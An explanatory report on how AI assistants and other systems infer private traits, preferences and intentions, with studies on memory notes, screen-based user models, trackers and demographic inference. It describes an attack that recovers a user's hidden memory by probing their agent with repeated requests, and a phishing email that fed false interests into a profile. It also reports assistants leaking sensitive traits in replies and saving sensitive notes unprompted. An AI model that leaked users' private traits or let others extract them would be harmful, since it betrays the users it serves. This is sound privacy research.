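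ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without a detected request. The researchers searched the message before each note for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found them in 84 cases. This search would miss requests phrased differently. The example terms in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The true share may therefore be somewhat below 96%, though it would take hundreds of missed requests to change the overall result.

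Dash and colleagues then used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to label what the notes contained. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, which European law protects most strictly. Of the participants, 54% had at least one note with special category data, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information on its own initiative. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time in a sample of 100 notes. The 28% is best read as the share of notes with details such as a name or occupation, since in a broader sense every note in a person's account is about that person.

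Of the notes, 52% described a mental state. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. But this category also includes ordinary preferences. Of the mental-state notes, 73% recorded a desire, which the researchers defined to include preferences, wishes and goals, and 14% recorded an emotion. The share of notes with intimate psychological detail is therefore well below 52%.

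The study's figure of 84% for notes "directly grounded" in what users said is the average share of words in a note that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier notes. A false note can still score highly. If a man writes "my brother can't stop gambling" and the assistant saves "User can't stop gambling", three of the four words match, even though the note attributes the brother's problem to the user.

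A second test is more informative. GPT-4o compared each note with the user's history and judged that:

- 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had said
- 14% followed logically from it
- 5% had weak support
- 4% had no support, or contradicted it

One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some notes got low ratings only because GPT-4o had no access to files that the user had uploaded. Most of ChatGPT's notes therefore restated what users had told it, and between a seventh and a quarter were inferred. The restated facts also matter for privacy, because a remark made for one purpose becomes available in unrelated conversations.

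The sample was small and came from regular ChatGPT users on a survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for other people or other assistants. ChatGPT also changed in 2025, when OpenAI extended its memory so that it could draw on all of a user's past conversations automatically, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note. Counting saved notes does not measure what ChatGPT takes directly from old chats, and a user who reads every note will see only part of what it can use.

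### Assistants that watch the screen

Other systems build their picture from what people do on their computers. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes in screenshots, emails and notifications and produces statements about the user, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might infer with a confidence of 1.0 that the user has been invited to a wedding, and with 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

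With each new observation, a language model proposes statements about the user. The system searches its store for related statements, and the model rewrites them using the new evidence. In one example, the system had stored a statement that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the user messaged a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, the system replaced the statement with "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at 10 out of 10. Each statement also has a decay rate, so "is debugging a memory leak" loses weight faster than "is a Ph.D. student".

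In the main test, 18 people each ran 200 of their emails through the system and judged ten of its statements about them. They rated 76% as correct. Removing the search or rewriting step made little difference to accuracy (73% and 74%).

They did improve the confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, which takes the gap between each confidence and the outcome (1 if the statement is correct, 0 if not), squares it and averages the results. Lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without the search step scored 0.36. For comparison, a system that was right 76% of the time and gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would score:

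0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76² ≈ 0.18

Taken at face value, the individual scores were therefore only slightly better than giving every statement the same average figure. Most of the error came from underconfidence: statements were correct more often than their scores implied. Participants rated every statement with the top score as correct. The researchers consider underconfidence the safer mistake, but it has a drawback for privacy, because they also found that uncomfortably accurate statements often had low scores. A rule that hid only high-confidence statements would miss some of the most revealing ones.

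The 76% also depends on how specific the statements were. One correct statement was that a participant "is aware of the risks associated with investing", which is true of many people.

Participants flagged 7 of the 180 statements as violating their privacy preferences, even though the system had a filter meant to prevent this. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Another found that the system had treated the contents of a phishing email as the participant's own interests. Anyone who can email a person may therefore be able to add false information to that person's profile.

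Shaikh and colleagues also ran the system on the screens of five people for five days and reported similar results. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or of those acquaintances. Later projects have collected more data and tried to infer more from it. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) used a month of phone activity from 20 people, more than 360,000 actions, to predict what each person would do next. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that gives a model a few recent screenshots. The model looks for signs that the user is stuck, then states the user's immediate goal.

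A screen shows only part of someone's life. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), researchers recorded participants' screens for a week and used the recordings to infer their life goals. Participants described relationships and health as central to their goals, but the recordings contained little about either, so the inferred goals leaned towards computer work. One participant forgot that the system was running and asked about its privacy protections only afterwards.

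### How an assistant's replies reveal what it knows

An assistant that writes emails or makes bookings can reveal parts of this picture to other people without stating them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) created ten fictional users, each with 27 ordinary memory notes. They then added three notes pointing to one of ten sensitive facts, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. The assistant answered a routine message on the user's behalf, for example about a conference hotel or a company dinner. The researchers excluded implausible combinations, such as pregnant men, which left 950 cases.

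The researchers gave a separate model only the reply and had it guess the writer's private traits. They counted a leak only if the task did not require the sensitive information. They also generated replies without the sensitive notes and subtracted the rate at which the model still guessed the trait from those replies. The table shows how often replies explicitly mentioned the trait and how often the model's first guess was right, both with ordinary instructions and with an added instruction not to overshare.

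| Model | Named, ordinary | Guessed, ordinary | Named, privacy instruction | Guessed, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction nearly eliminated outright disclosure in most models and barely reduced how well they completed the tasks, but many replies still revealed the trait indirectly. For example, models asked for a fridge for temperature-sensitive medication or a return before sundown on Friday. Removing the name of the condition from the notes made almost no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol under the privacy instruction, because the assistant could work out what someone with those medical supplies would need, and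 the guesser could infer the condition from that need.

The percentages overstate the risk from any one email. Huang and colleagues generated five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the trait, so a 21% rate could mean that a single reply reveals it anywhere from about 5% to 21% of the time. The guesser was also looking for secrets, which a busy hotel clerk probably would not do, although a company could run similar software on every message it receives. Some users would be glad if the assistant asked for a fridge. Huang and colleagues suggest that it could ask whether the room has one without mentioning medication, and get the user's approval when a reply might still reveal something sensitive.

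The recipient in InferPriv reads a single reply and doesn't probe for more. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who deliberately questions another person's assistant. The attacker can make only ordinary requests and can't see the assistant's memory or ask about it.

The attacker looks for choices the assistant makes that the request left open. If the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the assistant suggests only vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then asks for something different, such as catering, to see whether the assistant again chooses vegetarian food. The attacker keeps a claim only if later choices support it and none contradict it, as a meat-heavy menu would here.

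Li and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1, giving credit for both finding the hidden facts and avoiding false claims. Their method scored 0.619 across four sets of test tasks, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100. Choosing each question in light of the earlier answers improved the score substantially. On a smaller set of cases, the full method scored 0.651, compared with 0.281 for a fixed list of about as many questions. The attack also recovered facts from commercial memory services run by Google, Amazon and Mem0, though the user histories were synthetic and the researchers tested only facts that the services had retained. Hiding the notes therefore gives limited protection while they still affect what the assistant does.

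### Advertising and trackers

The companies that run assistants can also use conversations to choose advertisements. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI assistant to select ads and posts on its platforms in most countries. At launch, it excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Meta said that someone who talks about hiking, for example, might see ads for hiking boots. It also said it would not show ads based on conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation.

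OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. At launch, it said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. It also said it kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and gave advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

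These limits apply to the subject of a conversation, so they don't rule out proxies, just as Facebook's ban on sensitive categories didn't. For example, requests for very cheap recipes and for help with a letter to a landlord together suggest money trouble. A click can also reveal what a user was discussing, even if the advertiser never sees the chat. If a lender's ad appears only in conversations about overdue bills, the lender can guess that anyone who clicks it was discussing overdue bills.

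Some chatbot sites have sent parts of conversations directly to advertising companies. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 sites in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and 17 offering help with health, law or education. They opened accounts, asked set questions and recorded what each site sent to trackers, which are code from other companies that measures visits and advertising. Twenty-one sites sent trackers the titles of conversations, and nine sent the user's exact words.

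Much of this seems to result from ordinary web design. Trackers routinely read the title of a page, which on a shopping site might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the user's question, so trackers collect the summary too. One site, You.com, put the whole question in the page's web address, so any tracker that recorded the address also recorded the question. Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay visits, read the text on the page.

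On 15 of the 21 sites, the same tracking company received both the user's email address, sometimes in scrambled form, and the conversation title or question. AI Lawyer sent both in one request to Meta and in another to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Some health sites sent trackers the exact text of a test message about anxiety and trouble sleeping. Several sites said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising.

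Bekos and colleagues could see what data the trackers received but not how the trackers' owners used it. They tested free web versions from one place in the United States and accepted all cookies, so people who are elsewhere or refuse cookies may be less exposed. ChatGPT and Grok were among the sites that sent titles to trackers, and both have since removed those trackers.

A site can also use conversations for advertising without any outside tracker. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 chatbots and found that three, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, contacted no other companies. But Google and Meta run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, so they could use what people type without sending it elsewhere. A test that looks only for outside trackers would not detect this.

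## Can behaviour reveal what a person really wants or intends?

Behaviour can show what a person wants only if we assume something about how that person turns wants into actions. Recommenders and advertising systems mostly don't need this assumption, because they only need to predict what a user will do next. If someone scrolls until 2 a.m. every night, it is easy to predict that they will do it again, but much harder to tell whether they are enjoying themselves or wish they could stop. Data from more nights may not help.

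### Planning run backwards

A woman walking down a street pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with this example and propose that observers explain such actions by running planning in reverse. The observer considers each goal the person might have, asks how likely the actions would be if that were the goal, and gives more weight to goals that are common to begin with:

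P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the same updating as in the debt example, except that the observer now needs a theory of choice to supply P(actions | goal). People don't always choose the best option, so a common assumption is that they choose better options more often:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β measures how consistently someone picks the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost never choose the worse one.

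Suppose visitors to the debt-advice page can click on "Compare loans" or on an article about how debts build up. One in five visitors wants to borrow, and the rest want to understand a relative's troubles. For would-be borrowers the loan link is worth 2 and the article 0. For worried relatives the loan link is worth 0 and the article 1. With β = 1, borrowers click the loan link 88% of the time and relatives 27% of the time, so the probability that someone who clicks it wants to borrow is:

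0.2 × 0.88 / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.27) ≈ 45%

The same click implies a probability of 84% if visitors are more consistent (β = 3), but the probability stays at 20% if they click at random. The observer's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rational they assume visitors are.

Baker and colleagues tested their theory with animations of figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. Their model penalised longer steps, so a figure with a fixed goal should take a short route to it. People who watched the animations inferred goals roughly as the model predicted, but the researchers had to compare several versions of it, including one in which a figure could change its goal halfway. They call the problem of inferring goals from actions "ill-posed", because actions alone provide too little information without strong prior knowledge of what people tend to want. To simplify the problem,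 they also assumed that each figure knew the whole maze. A website visitor, however, might click "Compare loans" believing that it leads to free advice, and an observer who overlooked that false belief would infer the wrong goal.

In AI research, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses a closely related problem. It assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and tries to recover the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to how good each outcome is. Even under this generous assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the paper first describes the set of all that fit. This set always includes the function that assigns zero to every outcome, because someone who cares about nothing can't do better by acting differently.

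### Two people who scroll past midnight

Ana and Ben each decide every night whether to keep scrolling or go to sleep. Ana values scrolling at 2 and sleep at 1. Ben values sleep at 2 and scrolling at 1, but he also has an impulse worth 2 that pulls him towards scrolling. With β = 1, their chances of scrolling are:

Ana: exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 73%

Ben: exp(1 + 2) / (exp(1 + 2) + exp(2)) ≈ 73%

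The chance of scrolling depends only on the gap between the two options, which is 1 for both people. A night of scrolling is therefore equally likely from either, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand nights would leave an observer as unsure as at the start. A recommender that predicts a 73% chance of scrolling is right about both people. If its designers then make the feed more absorbing at midnight, Ana gets more of what she values, while Ben loses sleep, which he values more than scrolling.

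A different kind of choice could distinguish Ana from Ben. Suppose the app lets users set a lock at noon that closes it at bedtime, and that Ben feels no impulse at noon. He would then set the lock 73% of the time and Ana only 27%. A few days of such choices would identify Ben fairly reliably, but only if the observer accepts that his noon choices reflect what he really wants. Someone could object that at noon Ben chooses what he thinks he ought to want, and that he is more honest at midnight. Data on when he sets the lock can't settle that disagreement.

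### Why more data does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which covers everything that turns the rewards into actions, including skill, habit and bias. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

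An observer cannot recover a person's reward function, or what they want, from their behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning wants into actions) connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. A helper who acts on a guess about the person's wishes could therefore do great harm. Whatever the helper does, under some possible reward function the result falls short of the best available one by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

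Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help either. Three absurd explanations of Ben are about as short as a description of his behaviour:

- he wants nothing and simply acts as he does
- he wants, at each moment, exactly what he is doing
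- he wants the reverse of what he does at each moment, and always chooses what he wants least

A realistic account, in which Ben values sleep but gets tired and gives in to impulses, takes a longer program. Reversing every value and the way he acts on it gives a program of about the same length, in which he behaves identically but wants the opposite.

This part of the argument is weaker than the one-line proof because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and argue only that the result holds for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

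Nobody would seriously believe that Ben wants the reverse of everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people bring assumptions about one another that they didn't get from observation alone. Researchers can build such assumptions into a model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that assumes people may have specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimates the biases and preferences together. If Ben's impulse is such a bias, it should weaken when he chooses in advance, so his choices at noon become good evidence of what he wants. The approach is only as reliable as its list of biases, because a model with no term for a habit will treat that habit as a preference.

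The observer can also ask Ben. His answer is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies, and the observer has to assume that he is honest and knows what he wants. For many everyday questions, this is safer than assuming that his scrolling reflects his wishes. Asking also lets Ben decide what to disclose, whereas a company can infer his regrets from his bedtime without his cooperation.

### What users click and what they say they want

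Social media companies have millions of users like Ana and Ben and rank posts mainly by what people do. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, counted staying on a tweet for two minutes as engagement, along with replying and retweeting. A reader might stay that long out of interest or disgust.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. The users in the model have inconsistent preferences, so some spend a long time on the platform but get little out of it. A series of changes can also steadily raise engagement, which would look like success to a company that measured nothing else, until users abruptly quit "cold turkey".

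In the same model, more engagement sometimes makes people happier, depending on how the content changes. For example, a video service could increase viewing time by finding better documentaries or by ending each clip on a cliffhanger. The company would need evidence other than viewing time to know whether its users were better off.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such evidence from 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised feed before they could see them. The researchers also assembled a chronological feed from the ten most recent tweets by accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to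 see tweets like it. The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Participants wanted the personalised tweets very slightly more overall, but wanted the personalised political tweets less. The personalised feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side (+0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of that side (−0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, since Twitter benefits when users come back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, more anxious and sadder. Twitter's own experiments had already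 found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though, by users' own account, it barely improved the feed.

The chronological feed already reflects each person's choice of whom to follow, so the experiment isolates the effect of ranking better than a comparison of popular and unpopular tweets would. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users overall, and they rated every tweet carefully, unlike people scrolling through their feeds. The experiment also captured a single moment, and over time engagement ranking may change whom people follow and what people tweet, which would alter the chronological feed too.

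Ranking by stated preference has its own problems. From the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, Milli and colleagues picked the ten that the person most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan than the personalised feed, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly fell. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, it fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. That improvement came from a judgement about what is good for readers, which they had not expressed in their ratings.

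Platforms usually lack survey answers for most posts, so several research groups have tried to combine the answers they do have with behaviour. An earlier method by Milli and others uses passive signals, such as watch time, only to the extent that they agree with what users say they want. Another, by Agarwal and colleagues, uses when people return to a platform, on the theory that returning reflects a more considered preference than staying. This second method could misjudge Ben. If his impulse also makes him open the app each night, he returns as regularly as Ana does, and an app designed to exploit his compulsion would appear to serve him.

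### When a conversation suggests violence

An AI company has to make a similar inference, with far more at stake, when a user writes about killing someone. Even explicit words could come from a novelist, someone frightened by an intrusive thought, someone angry who will never act, or someone planning an attack. An intention also concerns the future, so if police arrest a man before he acts, nobody learns whether he would have gone through with it.

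OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews what users write. Automated systems, including language models, scan the text and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged material in the context of the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case to colleagues for deeper investigation. In these investigations, OpenAI assesses the risk against structured criteria and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

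OpenAI published this procedure after a case in which it had not gone to the police. The German broadcaster DW reported that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). The automated system had detected the account, and staff had considered both banning it and referring it to police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting banned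 users had missed.

O'Leary also said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because someone may plan violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. When a user has named a victim and a date, reviewers work largely from declared data. Without those details they must rely more on inference, so looser criteria will catch more people who are planning violence and also more who are not.

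OpenAI began working with experts on the new criteria several months before the letter, and so before the attack. It had banned the account by then but still did not report it. New criteria do little about people a company has already banned unless its staff review the old cases.

The argument for disclosure is strongest in cases like the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Banning an account only removes a tool, and the attacker got another account. Police, unlike an AI company, can visit a home, check for weapons and compare the messages with earlier reports. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold for reporting. The province sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the claim is based on the failure to notify authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

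After the shooting, OpenAI gave the main argument against broad disclosure, which is that referring too many people to police could cause distress and unintended consequences, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*. Very few users are planning an attack, so even careful reviewers may report many people who are not. Some people with violent thoughts might also stop describing them to an assistant that could have encouraged them to get help, though it isn't known how often this happens.

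*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (Manşet Haber, 2026) reports that they released him because the investigation was delayed, so his release does not indicate that he was innocent.

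The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked evidence they needed to interpret his words. The meaning of "Yes, I would do it at night" depends on whether the user raised the subject or the assistant had asked a question about a story. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also reports that experts stress the need to examine the whole conversation. A company that reports a user could reduce this problem by sending both sides of the relevant exchange, though it would then disclose more.

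Police also request data themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. Referrals start with the company, whose staff decide whether a conversation is dangerous enough to refer. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to charges, how many conversations it had reviewed or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

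It is impossible to tell from these figures whether the looser criteria are working. The Tumbler Ridge case ended in murder, but outsiders don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI closed without anyone coming to harm. A legal reporting threshold would at least let a legislature, rather than a company, decide how much risk is acceptable, but lawmakers would need the same missing information to set it sensibly. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said whether the reports will include how many of the people it referred turned out to have a weapon or a plan.

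## How often are the inferences wrong, and what happens to people then?

When a system looks for something rare, it can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Many of the facts that people most want to keep private are rare.

### Why a 90% accurate system can be mostly wrong

Suppose 2% of an app's 100,000 users have a gambling problem. A classifier (software that sorts people into groups) correctly labels 90% of the users who have the problem and 90% of those who don't.

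| | Has the problem | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,800 | 11,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 88,200 | 88,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only a small minority of the flagged users have a gambling problem:

1,800 / 11,600 ≈ 16%

The other 9,800 are false positives, people the system wrongly flagged. Like the visitors to the debt-advice page who were not in debt, they outnumber the true cases because they come from a much larger group. The 200 gamblers the system missed are false negatives.

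The classifier was right about 90% of users overall, but a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 98%. Accuracy alone therefore says very little about how well a system finds a rare trait. Precision and recall say more. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 16%. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags, here 90%. Researchers often combine them in a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high:

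F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.155 × 0.90 / (0.155 + 0.90) ≈ 0.26

An advertiser might still be very pleased with this classifier. An untargeted ad would reach someone with a gambling problem 2% of the time. An ad sent to the flagged list would do so nearly eight times as often, and the wasted views cost little. A lender that used the same list to refuse loans would turn away up to 9,800 people for a problem they don't have. The lender would lose some business, but the people it refused would bear most of the harm.

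Most classifiers produce a score, and someone at the company chooses the cut-off above which the system acts. A higher cut-off would spare some of the 9,800 but miss more of the gamblers. Only a better classifier or better data can reduce both kinds of error.

### Guesses from Reddit comments

Researchers can measure errors only if they know the truth about the people being tested. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight attributes of each user, including age, sex, location and income. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time when allowed three. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers. In one example, modelled on the real comments, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work,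 and GPT-4 places the user in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

The study's 85.5% accuracy figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about facts those readers could find. The Reddit users had not supplied details such as their age or income, so Staab and colleagues worked these out from the comments and tested the models only on answers of which they were at least "quite certain". They had also picked comments from 381 forums likely to contain personal details. A model would probably do worse on users who reveal less.

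The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which replaced places, names, ages, dates and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the facts the researchers had rated easiest to find, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, of which there were at most 23. Removing the words that state a fact helps much less when the model relies on slang or context.

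In a further test, a chatbot tried to steer conversations so that users would reveal where they lived, their age and their sex. It guessed these correctly 59% of the time. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, because testing this on real people would have been unethical. The result therefore shows that such a chatbot is feasible, but not how well it would work with real people.

### A test against what users said about themselves

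Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better evidence of participants' true characteristics. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid participants recruited through a crowdworking platform in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also gave their age, gender and country.

Before removing anything, the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to count how often users disclosed personal information. It flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and half the users had disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. Work and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, while only 1.5% were about age and 0.3% about gender. The 34.5% is probably too high because the researchers instructed the model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said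 otherwise, so a question about a brother's debts could be counted as one about the user's own.

The researchers then had the model remove every message in which users described themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They also dropped users with very short histories, which left 1,057. The same model read the remaining messages and guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket.

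| Group | People | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Women | 360 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Men | 697 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 18–24 | 389 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 25–34 | 424 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 35–44 | 185 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
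| 45 and over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Llama's average F1 scores, weighted by group size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Guessing the most common answer for everyone would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A conventional statistical model did much worse than Llama on country (0.52) and gender (0.64) but almost as well on age (0.48).

The model correctly identified half of the women and 89% of the men. It labelled 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, and presumably gave no usable answer for the few others it missed. The recall figures imply an overall accuracy of about 76%. Labelling everyone a man would have been 66% accurate, because two thirds of the participants were men. GPT-4 had identified sex correctly for 98% of the Reddit profiles. The models and texts differ, but much of that gap probably reflects how Staab and colleagues chose their test cases.

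For country, the model could name any place in the world. When it answered "Pakistan" it was almost always right, but it gave that answer for only about half of the Pakistani users. According to the paper's discussion section, the model labelled the Nigerians and Pakistanis it misread as American or British. That can't be true of all of them, because there were about 140 and the model named the United States or Britain only 113 times in the run for which the paper gives a count. The model's precision for India was 0.88, which implies that it also labelled about 60 people from other countries as Indian.

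Among users it got right in the end, the model usually settled on the correct gender and country within the first 5% of their history. This figure is a little misleading for men, because a model that labels everyone male by default will appear to identify men immediately. On average, the model needed 37% of the history for women and 21% for men.

It is less clear how thoroughly the researchers anonymised the text. The introduction describes removing self-descriptions and the names of places and organisations, but the methods section describes using the name-finding tool only to count disclosures. If users' home cities remained in the messages, the high score for country would be much less surprising. Most Brazilians can also be identified because they write in Portuguese, whatever details are removed. The results for gender and age depend less on these clues to location.

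### The stereotypes behind the errors

The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each guess. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of these explanations and found four recurring assumptions:

- technical subjects, such as Linux or software engineering, suggest a man
- advanced technical skill suggests someone in a Western country
- fluent English without local slang or currency suggests an American
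- up-to-date interests suggest someone young

For example, the model placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets. A language model's explanation doesn't always match what produced its answer, so the explanations alone would be weak evidence. But the errors follow the same pattern, with women mistaken for men and older people for younger ones.

The result for older users may be partly due to their rarity, since only 59 participants were 45 or over. A model that has weak clues and always picks the most likely age bracket will seldom pick one it treats as rare, even without any stereotype about software.

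Some of these assumptions are true on average. More men than women work in software, so a question about Linux does raise the probability that the user is a man. A system goes wrong when it labels the user a man and ignores the uncertainty. Every system that treats the same clue this way will mislabel a woman who writes code all day, and collecting more of her messages may only make the label look more certain.

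For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses for age (0.54), education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches were best for gender (0.90) and income (0.62), and YouTube searches for religion (0.83). But 174 of the 212 were men, so always answering "male" would have scored about 0.74 for gender. All the participants were crowdworkers, who tend to be younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, so they may be easier to profile.

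### Personality is harder

Personality can't be checked against a record, as age can, so researchers compare the guess with the person's answers to a questionnaire. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model to sort users into three levels on each of the "Big Five" traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness).

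According to the abstract, the results were better than random "in multiple cases", which implies that in others they were not. The model did best when conversations covered revealing subjects. For extraversion, conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, the model put about 48% of users in the right group and 52% in the wrong one.

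The news article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives the model's best accuracy as 61%. The model predicted agreeableness and emotional stability well and conscientiousness poorly, and longer chat histories improved its accuracy. With three groups to choose from, 61% is much better than guessing, but the model still put about four in ten people in the wrong group for the trait it predicted best.

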